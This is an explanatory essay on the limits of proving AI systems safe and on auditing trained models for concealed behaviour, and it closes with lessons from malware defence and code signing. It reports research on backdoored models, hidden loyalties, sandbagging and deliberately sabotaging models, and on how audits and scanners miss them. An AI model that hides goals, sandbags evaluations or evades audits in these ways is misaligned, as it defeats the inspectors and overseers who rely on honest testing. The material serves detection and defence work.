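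Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues against building superintelligent machines, doubt that a proof about such a machine's behaviour in the world is possible even in principle. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the book's website, explains why using an attack called rowhammer. A proof based on a computer's circuit diagram might show that a program cannot change a certain memory cell. But if an attacker rapidly changes the cells on either side, the electrical disturbance can change the protected cell, even though the program never writes to it. The proof is correct about the diagram, but the diagram leaves out the influence that real transistors have on their neighbours.

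Rowhammer is a good example of δ, and it would defeat the array policy from the previous section. Proofs are still useful, because engineers who know about the attack can add it to their model, and disturbing transistors is harder than exploiting a programming mistake. NASA's engineers used proof in a similarly limited way when they checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered bugs in the program, but not a defective transistor or the landing itself.

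### Red lines

Russell (2024), in *AI*, suggests that governments draw "red lines" around obviously unacceptable behaviour rather than try to prove that a system is safe in general, because what counts as safe depends on context and culture. His examples are AI systems that copy themselves without permission, break into other computers, or advise terrorists on building biological weapons. Developers would have to prove in advance that their systems will not cross these lines, as the makers of medicines and aircraft already have to demonstrate safety. He wants the lines to be clear enough for a machine to detect violations automatically, and he would add a detector that nobody can remove and an off switch as a backup.

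People can agree that all three are wrong even if they can't state all three formally. The table shows what a specification might require in each case.

| Red line | A version someone could state formally | What this version misses |
|---|---|---|
| No copying itself without permission | The system never sends its weights outside a listed set of machines unless it holds a signed permission | Weights sent in disguised pieces; a second model trained to imitate the first; a person whom the system persuades to make the copy |
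| No breaking into other computers | The system contacts only listed machines and uses only passwords that their owners issued to it | Ordinary requests that trigger an unknown fault in a listed machine |
| No advice to terrorists on biological weapons | The system never outputs certain words or DNA sequences | The same advice in other words; advice spread over many innocent-looking questions; the identity of the person asking |

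The rule against copying is the easiest to strengthen, because a limit on outgoing data also applies to weights sent in disguised pieces. If the weights fill a terabyte even when compressed, a system that can send out only a gigabyte a day needs about 1,000 days to send them all, though it could send a smaller imitation of itself sooner.

The formal rule against break-ins is stricter than Russell's red line because it also forbids harmless contact with unlisted machines. A bank could accept that restriction for an agent that works only on the bank's own records, but an assistant that searches the web would be useless under it. The rule about weapons has no good formal version, since it depends on what a text means and what its reader will do with it. In general, a red line is easier to state when it concerns files, addresses and signatures, but most of the harms that would kill the most people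 are hard to describe in those terms.

A red line, like any other required proof, stops only developers who need approval. Russell therefore pairs red lines with hardware that cannot run software without a proof.

### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Most current AI systems are neural networks, so a proof that one respects a red line would have to account for its weights. Researchers most often try to prove a much simpler property, which Wasil and colleagues describe as certified robustness. It means that small changes to an input will not change the output. For a network *f*, an input *x* and a distance *r*, the verifier must show that *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* within distance *r* of *x*.

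A verifier can do this by passing ranges of numbers through the network instead of single values. Suppose an artificial neuron computes 2*a* − *b* and replaces any negative result with zero. If *a* lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and *b* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the result must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. The verifier passes that range to the next layer and continues until it reaches the output. If every value in the final range leads to the same answer, the property holds for all the inputs.

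The ranges tend to grow too wide. Suppose a later neuron subtracts one copy of that first result from another. The true answer is always zero, but a verifier that treats the copies as unrelated numbers calculates a range from −0.6 to 0.6. Over many layers, such errors can build up until the range includes every possible answer and proves nothing. More refined methods track how the numbers are related, but they need more computation.

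Hatfield-Dodds thinks even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. He adds that treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the proof but make its conclusions irrelevant to the real system. Omohundro agrees that direct proofs about transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are unlikely to be practical. He would instead put a gatekeeper between the network and the world and require a proof for each action, as the Airlock does. Wasil and colleagues found few formal safety guarantees of any kind for the most advanced systems in 2024.

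Certified robustness would not be a test for malice even with larger and faster verifiers, because it establishes only that a network treats similar inputs alike. A network that reliably gives harmful answers does that too. The inputs that trigger a backdoor can also be far from every input the verifier checks.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple had a chance to build the tools for guaranteed safe AI at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme aimed to create a language and a platform for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs. ARIA also paid six teams to study how specifications could reflect a society's values, so it recognised early on that choosing what to prove was not purely a technical job.

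The programme also planned to develop the machine learning that would use these tools. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists an £18 million call, posted in June 2025, for one team to lead this work. ARIA cancelled the call before choosing a team. In an explanation published that November (ARIA, 2025), the programme's director writes that he would probably have selected no team. He expected many of the abilities the programme needed to arrive without its help, because ordinary commercial models were improving so quickly. ARIA put its effort into the language and platform instead.

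Dalrymple was less hopeful about guarantees for the AI systems themselves. In January 2026, Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reported his view that the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He thought the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides.

The programme has since changed leaders and moved towards applications. Its new director, Nora Ammann, writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business and safety-critical fields. ARIA's team now expects to begin with cybersecurity and microelectronics. The programme is also giving a further £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in everyday use are correct, including code on millions of Android devices and systems for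 containing AI agents.

ARIA said it cancelled the machine-learning work because of the speed of AI progress, and it has not declared the specification problem unsolvable. But its first applications are in fields where engineers can describe the whole system and say fairly exactly what it should do. These applications are much closer to the array program than to a virus or a political speech.

### Cheaper proofs of the chosen statement

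Wasil and colleagues divide the use of formal arguments into two steps: finding a statement that would be evidence of safety if true, and then proving it. AI is making the second step much easier. In Tegmark's tests, AI systems that were given finished code proved that it met its specification in 68 per cent of cases. Writing both the code and the proof is harder. Few organisations have verified their software so far, partly because few people know how. Miyazono (2025), in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, expects automation to ease this shortage soon.

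A recipient doesn't need to trust the AI that wrote a proof, for the same reason that Necula and Lee's host did not need to trust a program's producer. But the proof still covers only part of what runs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib, a common data-compression program, that had a correctness proof in Lean. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. It found a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a program's allotted memory) in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof did not cover.

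AI can help with the first step too, by translating an engineering manual or a law into formal language. Somebody must then check that the translation means what people intended, and an AI from a hostile developer is a poor choice for that. Translation also cannot settle a question that people have not yet answered in ordinary words. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in AI regulation, beginning with "Define the harms and acceptable risks". How much risk of an epidemic to accept in return for faster medical research is a political decision that cannot be settled by mathematical proof.

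Proofs that are easy to produce also help a hostile developer. He can impress a buyer with thousands of valid theorems about a system's memory use, arithmetic and response times, and leave out the one that would reveal the harm. Buyers can protect themselves better by writing down the required statement before seeing the system, and rejecting any delivery that doesn't prove it.

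## Inspect a trained model for concealed behaviour

A regulator who cannot get a useful proof about a large neural network can still examine the network for signs of harm, which AI researchers call auditing. Auditing applies when a developer submits a disguised system for approval, because the inspector can make access a condition of approval.

| Access | What the inspector can do | What a hostile developer still controls |
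|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Ask questions and set up test situations | Everything behind the answers |
| Weights | Study the network's internal activity, compare it with other models, retrain copies | Which model he hands over |
| Training data | Search for examples that teach harmful behaviour | Whether the data are complete |
| Training records | Check that the declared data and computing time account for the model | Whether the records are genuine |
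| Staff and premises | Question people separately and copy files straight from the machines | Whom he told, and any site the inspector doesn't know about |

A 2025 Anthropic exercise suggests that auditors' access to a model matters a great deal. Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the software that scored its answers during training and to conceal that it did so, then asked four teams to find the hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded. Those three could examine the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. With one model and four teams, the exercise can't separate the effect of access from the skill of the teams, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The objective was also an odd choice for an adversary, since it resembles a flaw that training can produce by accident.

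Anthropic later gave an automated investigator the same challenge. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports a success rate of 42 per cent, but only 13 per cent under standard settings.

### What the answers reveal

An inspector who can only converse with a model sees only its responses to the prompts they think of. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10<sup>50</sup> possible ten-token prompts, so nobody can try them all.

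Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested this kind of inspection on models that secretly favoured a particular politician in narrow circumstances. They used three sizes of an open-weight model, from 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They tried five techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties, and collected 30 responses per technique from each model. No response revealed the loyalty when the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew the circumstances that activated it. When the auditor knew the politician, 0 to 17 per cent of responses revealed it, depending on the technique and the model.

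Telling an auditor what to look for can also produce false positives. Lamerton and Roger told an automated auditor which politician and which circumstances to test. It elicited behaviour that looked loyal in 40 per cent of conversations with the smallest altered model and in 70 per cent with the unaltered version of that model.

Sheshadri and colleagues studied a wider range of behaviour. They built 56 versions of one large model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI investigator made 16 attempts on each version with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time by conversation alone and 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Its average success rate across all the tools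 was 22.2 per cent against the versions that resisted most strongly.

These rates are probably higher than a real inspection would achieve, because the investigator gets ten guesses and knows there is something to find. All 56 versions had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a clean model. A hostile state might well want one of the 14 behaviours, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, but it would have little use for some of the others, such as flattery or growing steadily more cheerful.

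### What the weights reveal

An inspector who has the weights has a complete description of the network, but it consists of billions of unlabelled numbers. In the *AuditBench* tests, the tools that read or altered a model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that used only its text. In one case, a tool picked up signs of competitive programming problems inside a model that cheated on programming tests. The investigator had the right clue but asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

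The numbers are easier to interpret when the inspector also has a clean version of the same model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compare the two versions and translate the largest differences into a list of words. If someone retrained a model to talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top. Their best method ranked a word naming the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But they knew which word to look for, and they describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. A real inspector would have to work out which words in many such lists mattered.

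The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent detections were false, because the method had picked up signs of the retraining rather than of the backdoor. An inspector without such controls could accuse an honest developer who had merely adapted a model. Every method failed on some of the backdoors, including ones designed to evade it.

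A developer who trained a model from scratch may have no clean version to give the inspector. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make a substitute from a public model that they assume is clean. They retrain it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Ordinary prompts rarely set off a backdoor, so the substitute learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The inspector then looks for prompts on which the two models differ.

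Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of test prompts by this difference and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. The rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.91, while random rankings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. That assumption is reasonable for a trigger such as enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but an adversary could choose a more obscure one.

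Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no clean model. Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner extracts memorized text and tests pieces of it as possible triggers. A fragment of the trigger often activates the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean models.

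Microsoft reports that backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. These are probably more useful to an adversary, since a model that prints the same sentence whenever its trigger appears does little damage. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, far fewer than the most capable models. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorization in one of their backdoored models, so the scanner's main clue is not always present.

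### Backdoors that no inspector can find

Better inspection tools will not find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can plant some backdoors that no inspector could feasibly detect. Russell warned the Senate in 2023 that companies face this risk when they pay an outside service to train a model.

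*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that there are limits to how well some backdoors can be hidden. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels on training examples, which mark some inputs as triggers. The training procedure must learn to recognize a trigger from those examples, so a defender with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can repeat the procedure and learn to recognize it too. Kaneko's experiments on four language models were consistent with this argument.

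This helps a company that suspects someone tampered with its training data, and investigators after an attack, when they have examples of the trigger. It helps much less with a hostile developer's new model, because an inspector usually has no examples before the harm occurs, and the proof does not cover a developer who sets the weights directly.

### Data, records, staff and premises

Training data can reveal a planted behaviour without anyone triggering it. Lamerton and Roger took random samples of 100 conversations from the data used to train their altered models and had another AI model rate how worrying each one was. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the poisoned part. When about 3 per cent was poisoned, one of the three conversations with the highest rating did.

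At the higher level of poisoning, most of the conversations with the top rating were therefore worth following up. But a sample of 100 should contain 12 or 13 poisoned conversations at that level, so fewer than half of them got the top rating. Sampling is even less likely to find smaller amounts of poison. If one document in 100,000 is poisoned, a sample of 100 has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a poisoned document.

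A hostile developer can also leave the poisoned data out of what he gives an inspector. The inspector can look for such omissions by comparing the declared data with the training logs, the saved intermediate versions of the model and the computing time the developer paid for. If the developer declares a month of training but paid for six weeks, he has to explain the extra two weeks. The inspector can then repeat a short stretch of training from one saved version and check whether it produces the next one.

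Interviews with staff can expose forged records. A scheme that needs 30 engineers is difficult to keep secret if inspectors question them separately and the law protects anyone who reports it. Site visits let inspectors copy files themselves and look for undeclared machines. These methods are much weaker against a lone insider who told nobody, or a state that punishes people for talking. Researchers have measured how well they work far less than they have for tests of a model's answers and weights, so their detection rates are unknown.

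### False alarms

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because an inspection that flagged every model would catch every hostile developer. Two blind exercises that mixed harmful models with clean ones had opposite results.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on five versions of a Claude model, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher then had two hours to study the results. He identified all five models correctly. The agent's summary pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, because evidence from individual conversations got lost among thousands of others.

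Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the sabotaging models to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Their result shows that an audit can catch a model that takes little care to hide its goal.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a much harder task. A model sandbags when it performs worse on a test than it can, which would let a dangerous model pass as a weak one. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones with distracting but harmless habits. A second team, including staff from the UK AI Security Institute, spent up to 160 person-hours examining them. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three benign models as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly, which is worse than random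 guessing would do on average.

Taylor and colleagues say their set-up represents a malicious developer who wants to fool evaluators. It is therefore a better guide to that case than Anthropic's saboteurs, even though it includes so few models.

Their most useful finding for an inspector is that retraining on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved benign models too, so it could not reliably show which models had sandbagged. But an inspector who wants to know how dangerous a model could become can still retrain a copy, test it again and base the decision on the higher of the two scores. The retraining has to use the same kind of task as the test, because examples from other tasks did not work.

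Small tests also leave the false-alarm rate very uncertain. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing that well. An inspector would need to scan roughly 300 clean models without a false alarm to be fairly confident that the rate was below 1 per cent.

Even a false-positive rate of 1 per cent can produce far more false alarms than correct detections when harmful models are rare. If a site hosts one million models, of which 100 are harmful, a test that catches 99 per cent of harmful models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would flag about 99 harmful models and 9,999 harmless ones.

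| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 flagged models, 99 are harmful, or just under 1 per cent. If the site deleted every flagged model, it would remove about a hundred honest models for each harmful one.

A second test with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about 100 and still flag 98 of the harmful models, so about half of the models flagged twice would be harmful. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both flag models for the same harmless oddity, the second test will remove few of the false alarms.

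The same test works far better on a small group of models already under suspicion. If 100 of 1,000 models are harmful, it flags 99 of them and nine harmless ones, so about 92 per cent of the flags are correct. Inspectors should therefore concentrate on models intended for sensitive uses or from developers whose conduct has raised questions. The one harmful model that the test misses still matters, because the miss is less likely to be random when a hostile developer who knows the test will try to build a model that passes it.

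### Show that the model in use is the inspected one

A developer could submit a harmless model for inspection and then run a different one. After the inspection, somebody has to show that the model being run is the one that was inspected.

**Cryptographic fingerprints** are the easiest way to compare files. A standard procedure turns the weights into a short string of characters, which changes if even one weight changes. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a different file with the same fingerprint. At one gigabyte per second, a computer can fingerprint a terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes. The fingerprint should also cover the model's standing instructions, its tools and the software around it, because GTG-1002 built its attack system without changing Claude's weights. Any update to these parts then changes the fingerprint, so the inspector has to decide which updates need a new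 inspection.

A fingerprint is enough for a hospital that runs the model on its own machines. A customer who sends requests to the developer's server can't see which file the server loads, so they have to rely on one of three other methods.

**Attestation** is a signed report from hardware about which software it is running. It has little effect on speed. In 2024 benchmarks, the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips slowed most language-model requests by under 7 per cent. The customer has to trust the chip and its maker, and the developer may have the chip in its own building.

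**Proofs of inference** show mathematically that an answer came from the weights with a given fingerprint, so the customer doesn't have to trust the developer's hardware. But they take a long time to compute. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, when the pass itself normally takes a fraction of a second. Newer systems may be faster, but they would need to be thousands of times faster than zkLLM to prove every answer of a busy chatbot.

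Spot checks are a substitute that requires less computing. An inspector with a copy of the approved model can rerun 1 per cent of requests and compare the answers, using about 1 per cent of the original computing. This would quickly expose a developer who had replaced the model for everyone. If he replaced it for a single request, the inspector would have only a 1 per cent chance of checking that request.

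**Proofs of training** show that the weights came from the declared data and procedure. Kaizen, another system from 2024, needed 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million weights. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights and train for many thousands of steps, so for now inspectors would have to rerun parts of the training as a sample instead. Even a complete proof would not show that the data were harmless.

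All these methods establish which model is running. They don't detect backdoors, so if the inspector missed one, customers still receive the model that contains it.

### Refuse approval on evidence, but do not certify absence

When an inspector finds a trigger, anyone with the same model can enter the prompt and see what happens, so the decision to refuse approval doesn't depend on the inspector's judgement or on the reliability of the tool that found the trigger. An alarm without such a demonstration is weaker evidence. It justifies a longer inspection, and perhaps a delay for a model that would control a power grid, but the false alarms in Taylor and colleagues' exercise show why it should not count as proof of concealed behaviour.

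The inspector can also refuse approval when a developer withholds the weights, the data or the records, even without evidence of a backdoor. The developer then cannot get approval by allowing only the least effective kind of inspection.

An inspector who finds nothing learns less than one who finds harmful behaviour. They can certify that they found no harmful behaviour in the model with this fingerprint, using the listed access, methods and hours. They can also report how often the same methods caught planted behaviour in blind tests, provided the test models were disguised as well as a hostile developer's would be. They cannot certify that the model has no backdoor, because their search might have missed one and some backdoors are infeasible to find. A hospital that accepts the model should still limit what the model can access, as it would for software from a supplier it does not fully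 trust.

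## Learn from the record against malware

Computer users have faced the model inspector's problem for over forty years, because they constantly run programs from strangers without being able to prove them harmless. Russell says the record against malware gives no grounds for optimism about harmful AI. He mentions the drastic alternative of banning all intelligent machines, as people do in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's *Dune*. If anyone finds institutional solutions to malware, he adds, something less drastic might work for AI too.

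His remark does not distinguish between two kinds of defence that have had different results. One blocks programs known or suspected to be bad. The other, the allow-list, lets a computer run only programs that somebody has approved.

### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) proves that no program can correctly sort all programs into viruses and non-viruses. It defines a virus as a program that infects others by inserting a copy of itself, possibly modified, into them.

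Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, D. It always finishes, and it answers "virus" if a program would infect others and "clean" if it would not. Since D is a program, a virus writer can put a copy of it inside his own. Cohen calls the result `contradictory-virus`, and in simplified form it reads:

```
if D(contradictory-virus) = "clean":
    infect another program
otherwise:
    do nothing
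```

D can give only two answers about this program:

- If D answers "virus", the program does nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D is wrong.
- If D answers "clean", the program infects another one. It is therefore a virus, and D is wrong.

So D cannot exist. The proof makes no assumption about how D works, so it applies equally to a detector that uses AI.

Watching what a program does runs into the same difficulty as reading its code. Cohen's example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. A compiler that produces a new version of itself counts as a virus by his definition, yet programmers routinely use compilers this way for legitimate reasons. Whether this causes harm depends on the code the compiler is given, so anyone watching it still has to judge that code.

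The contradiction requires a detector that is right about every possible program, but in practice a defender can accept errors. If D outputs "virus" whenever its analysis is inconclusive, `contradictory-virus` does nothing, and the only harm is that the computer blocks a harmless program. Cohen suggests accepting false alarms and some misses to catch many viruses.

Any particular virus is detectable. One of Cohen's example viruses marks each file it infects with the number 1234567, and a computer that refuses files with that mark is safe from it. An attacker can change the mark, and the defender can then look for the new one. Cohen expected this contest to continue without a clear winner.

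A defender can also ask an easier question or accept fewer kinds of program. In the journal version of his results, *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) claimed only that defence was infeasible in large classes of systems. Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, define a related test of whether a program risks accessing something it shouldn't, which a computer can decide for a large class of program behaviours. Necula and Lee's host avoids the problem by rejecting any program that arrives without a proof. Cohen's theorem is therefore a serious obstacle to recognising every bad program, but a defender can still run only programs that have passed a check.

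### Block what is known to be bad

Antivirus companies began with malware signatures, which are patterns that identify a known malicious file. (These are different from the cryptographic signatures that developers attach to programs.) A company obtains a sample, picks out a pattern and sends it to its customers, whose computers block any file that contains it. This works well against repeated attacks, but somebody has to be attacked first. AV-TEST, a German testing laboratory, registers over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, many of them variants of older ones. A scanner that caught 99 per cent of them would still miss over 4,500 a day.

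Behaviour monitoring can catch a program that nobody has seen before, for example when it starts encrypting thousands of files. Cohen warned that an attacker who knows the alarm threshold can stay below it, but noted that this slows the attack and gives the victim more time to notice. The monitoring software needs wide powers over the computer, so it becomes part of the trusted base, and a fault in it can disable the machine. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines.

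A patch removes the flaw that malware exploits, but only on machines where it is installed. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the ransomware WannaCry used two months later. The attack still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health service trusts in England because the infected machines did not have the patch.

### Run only what somebody has approved

Code signing is the most common basis for an allow-list. A company, the certificate authority, checks a developer's identity and issues a certificate. The developer then attaches a cryptographic signature to each program. The signature shows who released the program and that nobody has changed it since. A hostile developer who gets a certificate can therefore sign malware.

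Kim, Kwon and Dumitras made the first systematic measurement of this abuse on Windows in *Certified Malware* (2017). According to Threatpost's *Assessing Weaknesses in Public Key Infrastructure*, they examined over 150,000 malware samples from 2014 and found 325 that were signed. Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software* reports that 189 of these signatures were valid, or about one for every 800 samples examined. *MALET & Katalina* (2026) found a higher share on Apple's Macs, where 2,869 of the 44,804 malicious programs it analysed, or 6.4 per cent, carried certificates from trusted authorities. Some of the samples with withdrawn certificates belonged to NukeSped, a malware family that security researchers attribute to North Korea.

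These low shares are some evidence that certificates are hard for criminals to get. They could also mean that most malware doesn't need a certificate, because Windows has long let people run unsigned programs after a warning. A signed program can also do more damage than an unsigned one, because antivirus software often skips signed files, as Kim and colleagues point out. Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, carried signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies.

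*Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Gates and colleagues, 2018) investigated four leading underground sellers of Windows certificates. It found that by 2017 malware authors had come to mostly buy certificates from such sellers, rather than steal them or apply directly to a certificate authority.

When an authority learns of abuse, it should revoke the certificate so that computers stop trusting it. But about two thirds of compromised certificates had not been revoked, according to an earlier finding cited in the slides for *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018), a study of revocation. *The Broken Shield* also found that revocation could fail because the authority chose the wrong date. Each signature carries a timestamp, and signatures made before the revocation date stay valid so that honest developers' older programs keep working. If a thief signs malware in March and the authority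 revokes the certificate from June, the malware still passes the check. Revoking from March would stop it, but would also disable every honest program that the certificate's owner had signed since then. In other cases, the computers that needed the revocation information never received it.

Start-up checks have had similar trouble. Malware that takes control before the operating system loads can hide from everything that runs later, so most personal computers use Secure Boot, which checks the signature of each start-up program before running it. Two weaknesses have made it possible to get past this check without breaking the cryptography. In 2023 the security company ESET confirmed that malware called BlackLotus could do so on fully updated Windows 11 machines by using an old start-up program with a flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw over a year earlier but had not yet withdrawn its approval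 of the old version, partly because older recovery discs depended on it. In 2024 another company, Binarly, found that manufacturers had shipped hundreds of computer models with test keys, some labelled "DO NOT TRUST".

App stores review the program as well as checking its developer. Frey (2025) reported in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* that Google had found over 50 times more malware from apps downloaded from the internet than on its Google Play store. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) put the figure at over 90 times for sideloaded apps, meaning apps installed from outside Google Play. Google has an interest in the comparison and didn't explain in the 2025 announcement how it counted, so the two figures don't reliably show whether the gap is growing.

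Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge independently measured a smaller gap, using a security company's records from 12 million Android devices in 2019. Google Play accounted for 87 per cent of all installations and 67 per cent of unwanted ones. Other sources supplied 13 per cent of installations but 33 per cent of unwanted ones, so an app from elsewhere was about three times as likely to be unwanted. "Unwanted" includes nuisances such as aggressive advertising, so this doesn't contradict Google's figure for malware. The records show that a store can be much safer than its rivals and still deliver most of the bad apps, because it delivers most of the apps overall.

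### Google's identity check for Android developers

Google is now extending approval to apps from outside its store. Frey, a Google vice-president, announced in August 2025 that every app on a certified Android device would have to come from a developer whose identity Google had verified. Certified devices are those that ship with Google's services. F-Droid, a free catalogue of open-source apps, estimates that certified devices make up over 95 per cent of Android devices outside China (cited in The Hacker News, 2026).

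A developer with a full account pays $25, provides a government identity document and registers each app along with evidence of the key that signs it. Google does not review what the app does. Frey compares this to an airport identity check, which is separate from the bag search. The aim is to stop criminals from returning under a new name the day after Google removes their app. Brazil's banking federation and ministries in Indonesia and Thailand welcomed the plan.

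The exemptions are broad. Google's *Frequently asked questions* lists these:

- People can install any app from a computer with a developers' tool called ADB.
- Companies can install unregistered apps on devices they manage.
- Developers in sanctioned countries do not have to verify.
- Students and hobbyists can share apps with a limited number of devices without paying or showing identification. The limit was 20 devices, and Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026) reports that Google has raised it to 50.
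- Anyone else can use what Google calls the advanced flow.

The advanced flow defends against fraudsters who talk victims through an installation over the phone. The user turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them and restarts the phone, which cuts off any call or remote connection. They then wait a day and confirm the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. After that they can install unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely, with a warning each time.

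The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that a gate invites governments to use it. It points out that Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting the activities of US immigration officers, at least partly because of threats from the US government, and that Google quickly followed. A developer whose app helps dissidents avoid surveillance might also have to trust Google not to hand over his name. Nextcloud, a software company, is one of over 30 organisations that signed an open letter against the plan. The signatories want Google to drop compulsory registration for apps distributed outside its store, according to CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google's planned mandatory developer registration for Android*. A petition had 318,500 signatures when Cybernews published *Users accuse Google of trying to make Android more like iOS*.

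The campaign site Keep Android Open overstates its case when it claims that developers will no longer be able to share an app with friends and family without Google's approval, since the advanced flow still allows this. But the campaign has a good reply, which Cybernews quotes: Google delivers the advanced flow through its own services and can restrict or remove it at any time without the user's consent.

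Keverenge's *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (2026) reports that the rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Frey had said that any app installed on a certified device in those countries would need a verified developer, but Google applied the rule only to seven participating stores, including its own and Samsung's, and exempted directly sideloaded apps until 2027. Tarde's *Google aperta regras para aplicativos no Brasil; entenda* reported the same limits from Brazil after the launch. Infobae's *Android comienza a bloquear APK no verificados en varios países* (2026) mentions early, unconfirmed reports from users that apps from F-Droid and the code-sharing site GitHub may be affected too, which conflict with Google's stated rules.

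Google's results so far cover registration, not malware. Help Net Security reports that developers have registered millions of apps and that, by Google's figures, these account for over 99 per cent of Android installations worldwide. This shows that a platform owner can register nearly all the software people use within a year. It is weak evidence about safety, because the first phase left out the sideloaded apps that were the reason for the scheme, and Google Play had required verification since 2023. The real test starts in January 2027, when Google begins extending the rule to every country and, over several months, to every source of apps. UA.News' *Google to begin verifying Android app developers worldwide in January 2027* gives 1 March 2027 as the expected date for full operation. The trade in signing certificates suggests that the price of verified accounts will be worth watching after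 that, because if criminals can buy them cheaply, they will distribute malware under other people's names.

### What AI has changed since 2025

AI has so far made familiar attacks cheaper and faster. Agents that rewrite detected malware, as GTG-20006's did, make malware signatures less effective because the defender needs a new sample for every version. An allow-list doesn't have this weakness, because a rewritten program is still unapproved and altering a signed program invalidates its digital signature.

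Patching has also become more urgent now that systems such as exploit_agent can use an update to work out an attack. WannaCry's victims had not installed a patch that had been available for two months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in May 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use by attackers had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

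In November 2025 Google's threat-intelligence team described malware that queries a language model while it runs. Russian military hackers used one such program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. Another, PROMPTFLUX, used Google's own Gemini model to rewrite its code, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it while the program still appeared to be experimental. When the model runs on a company's servers, defenders have a new way to disrupt such malware, because the company can cut off its access to the model.

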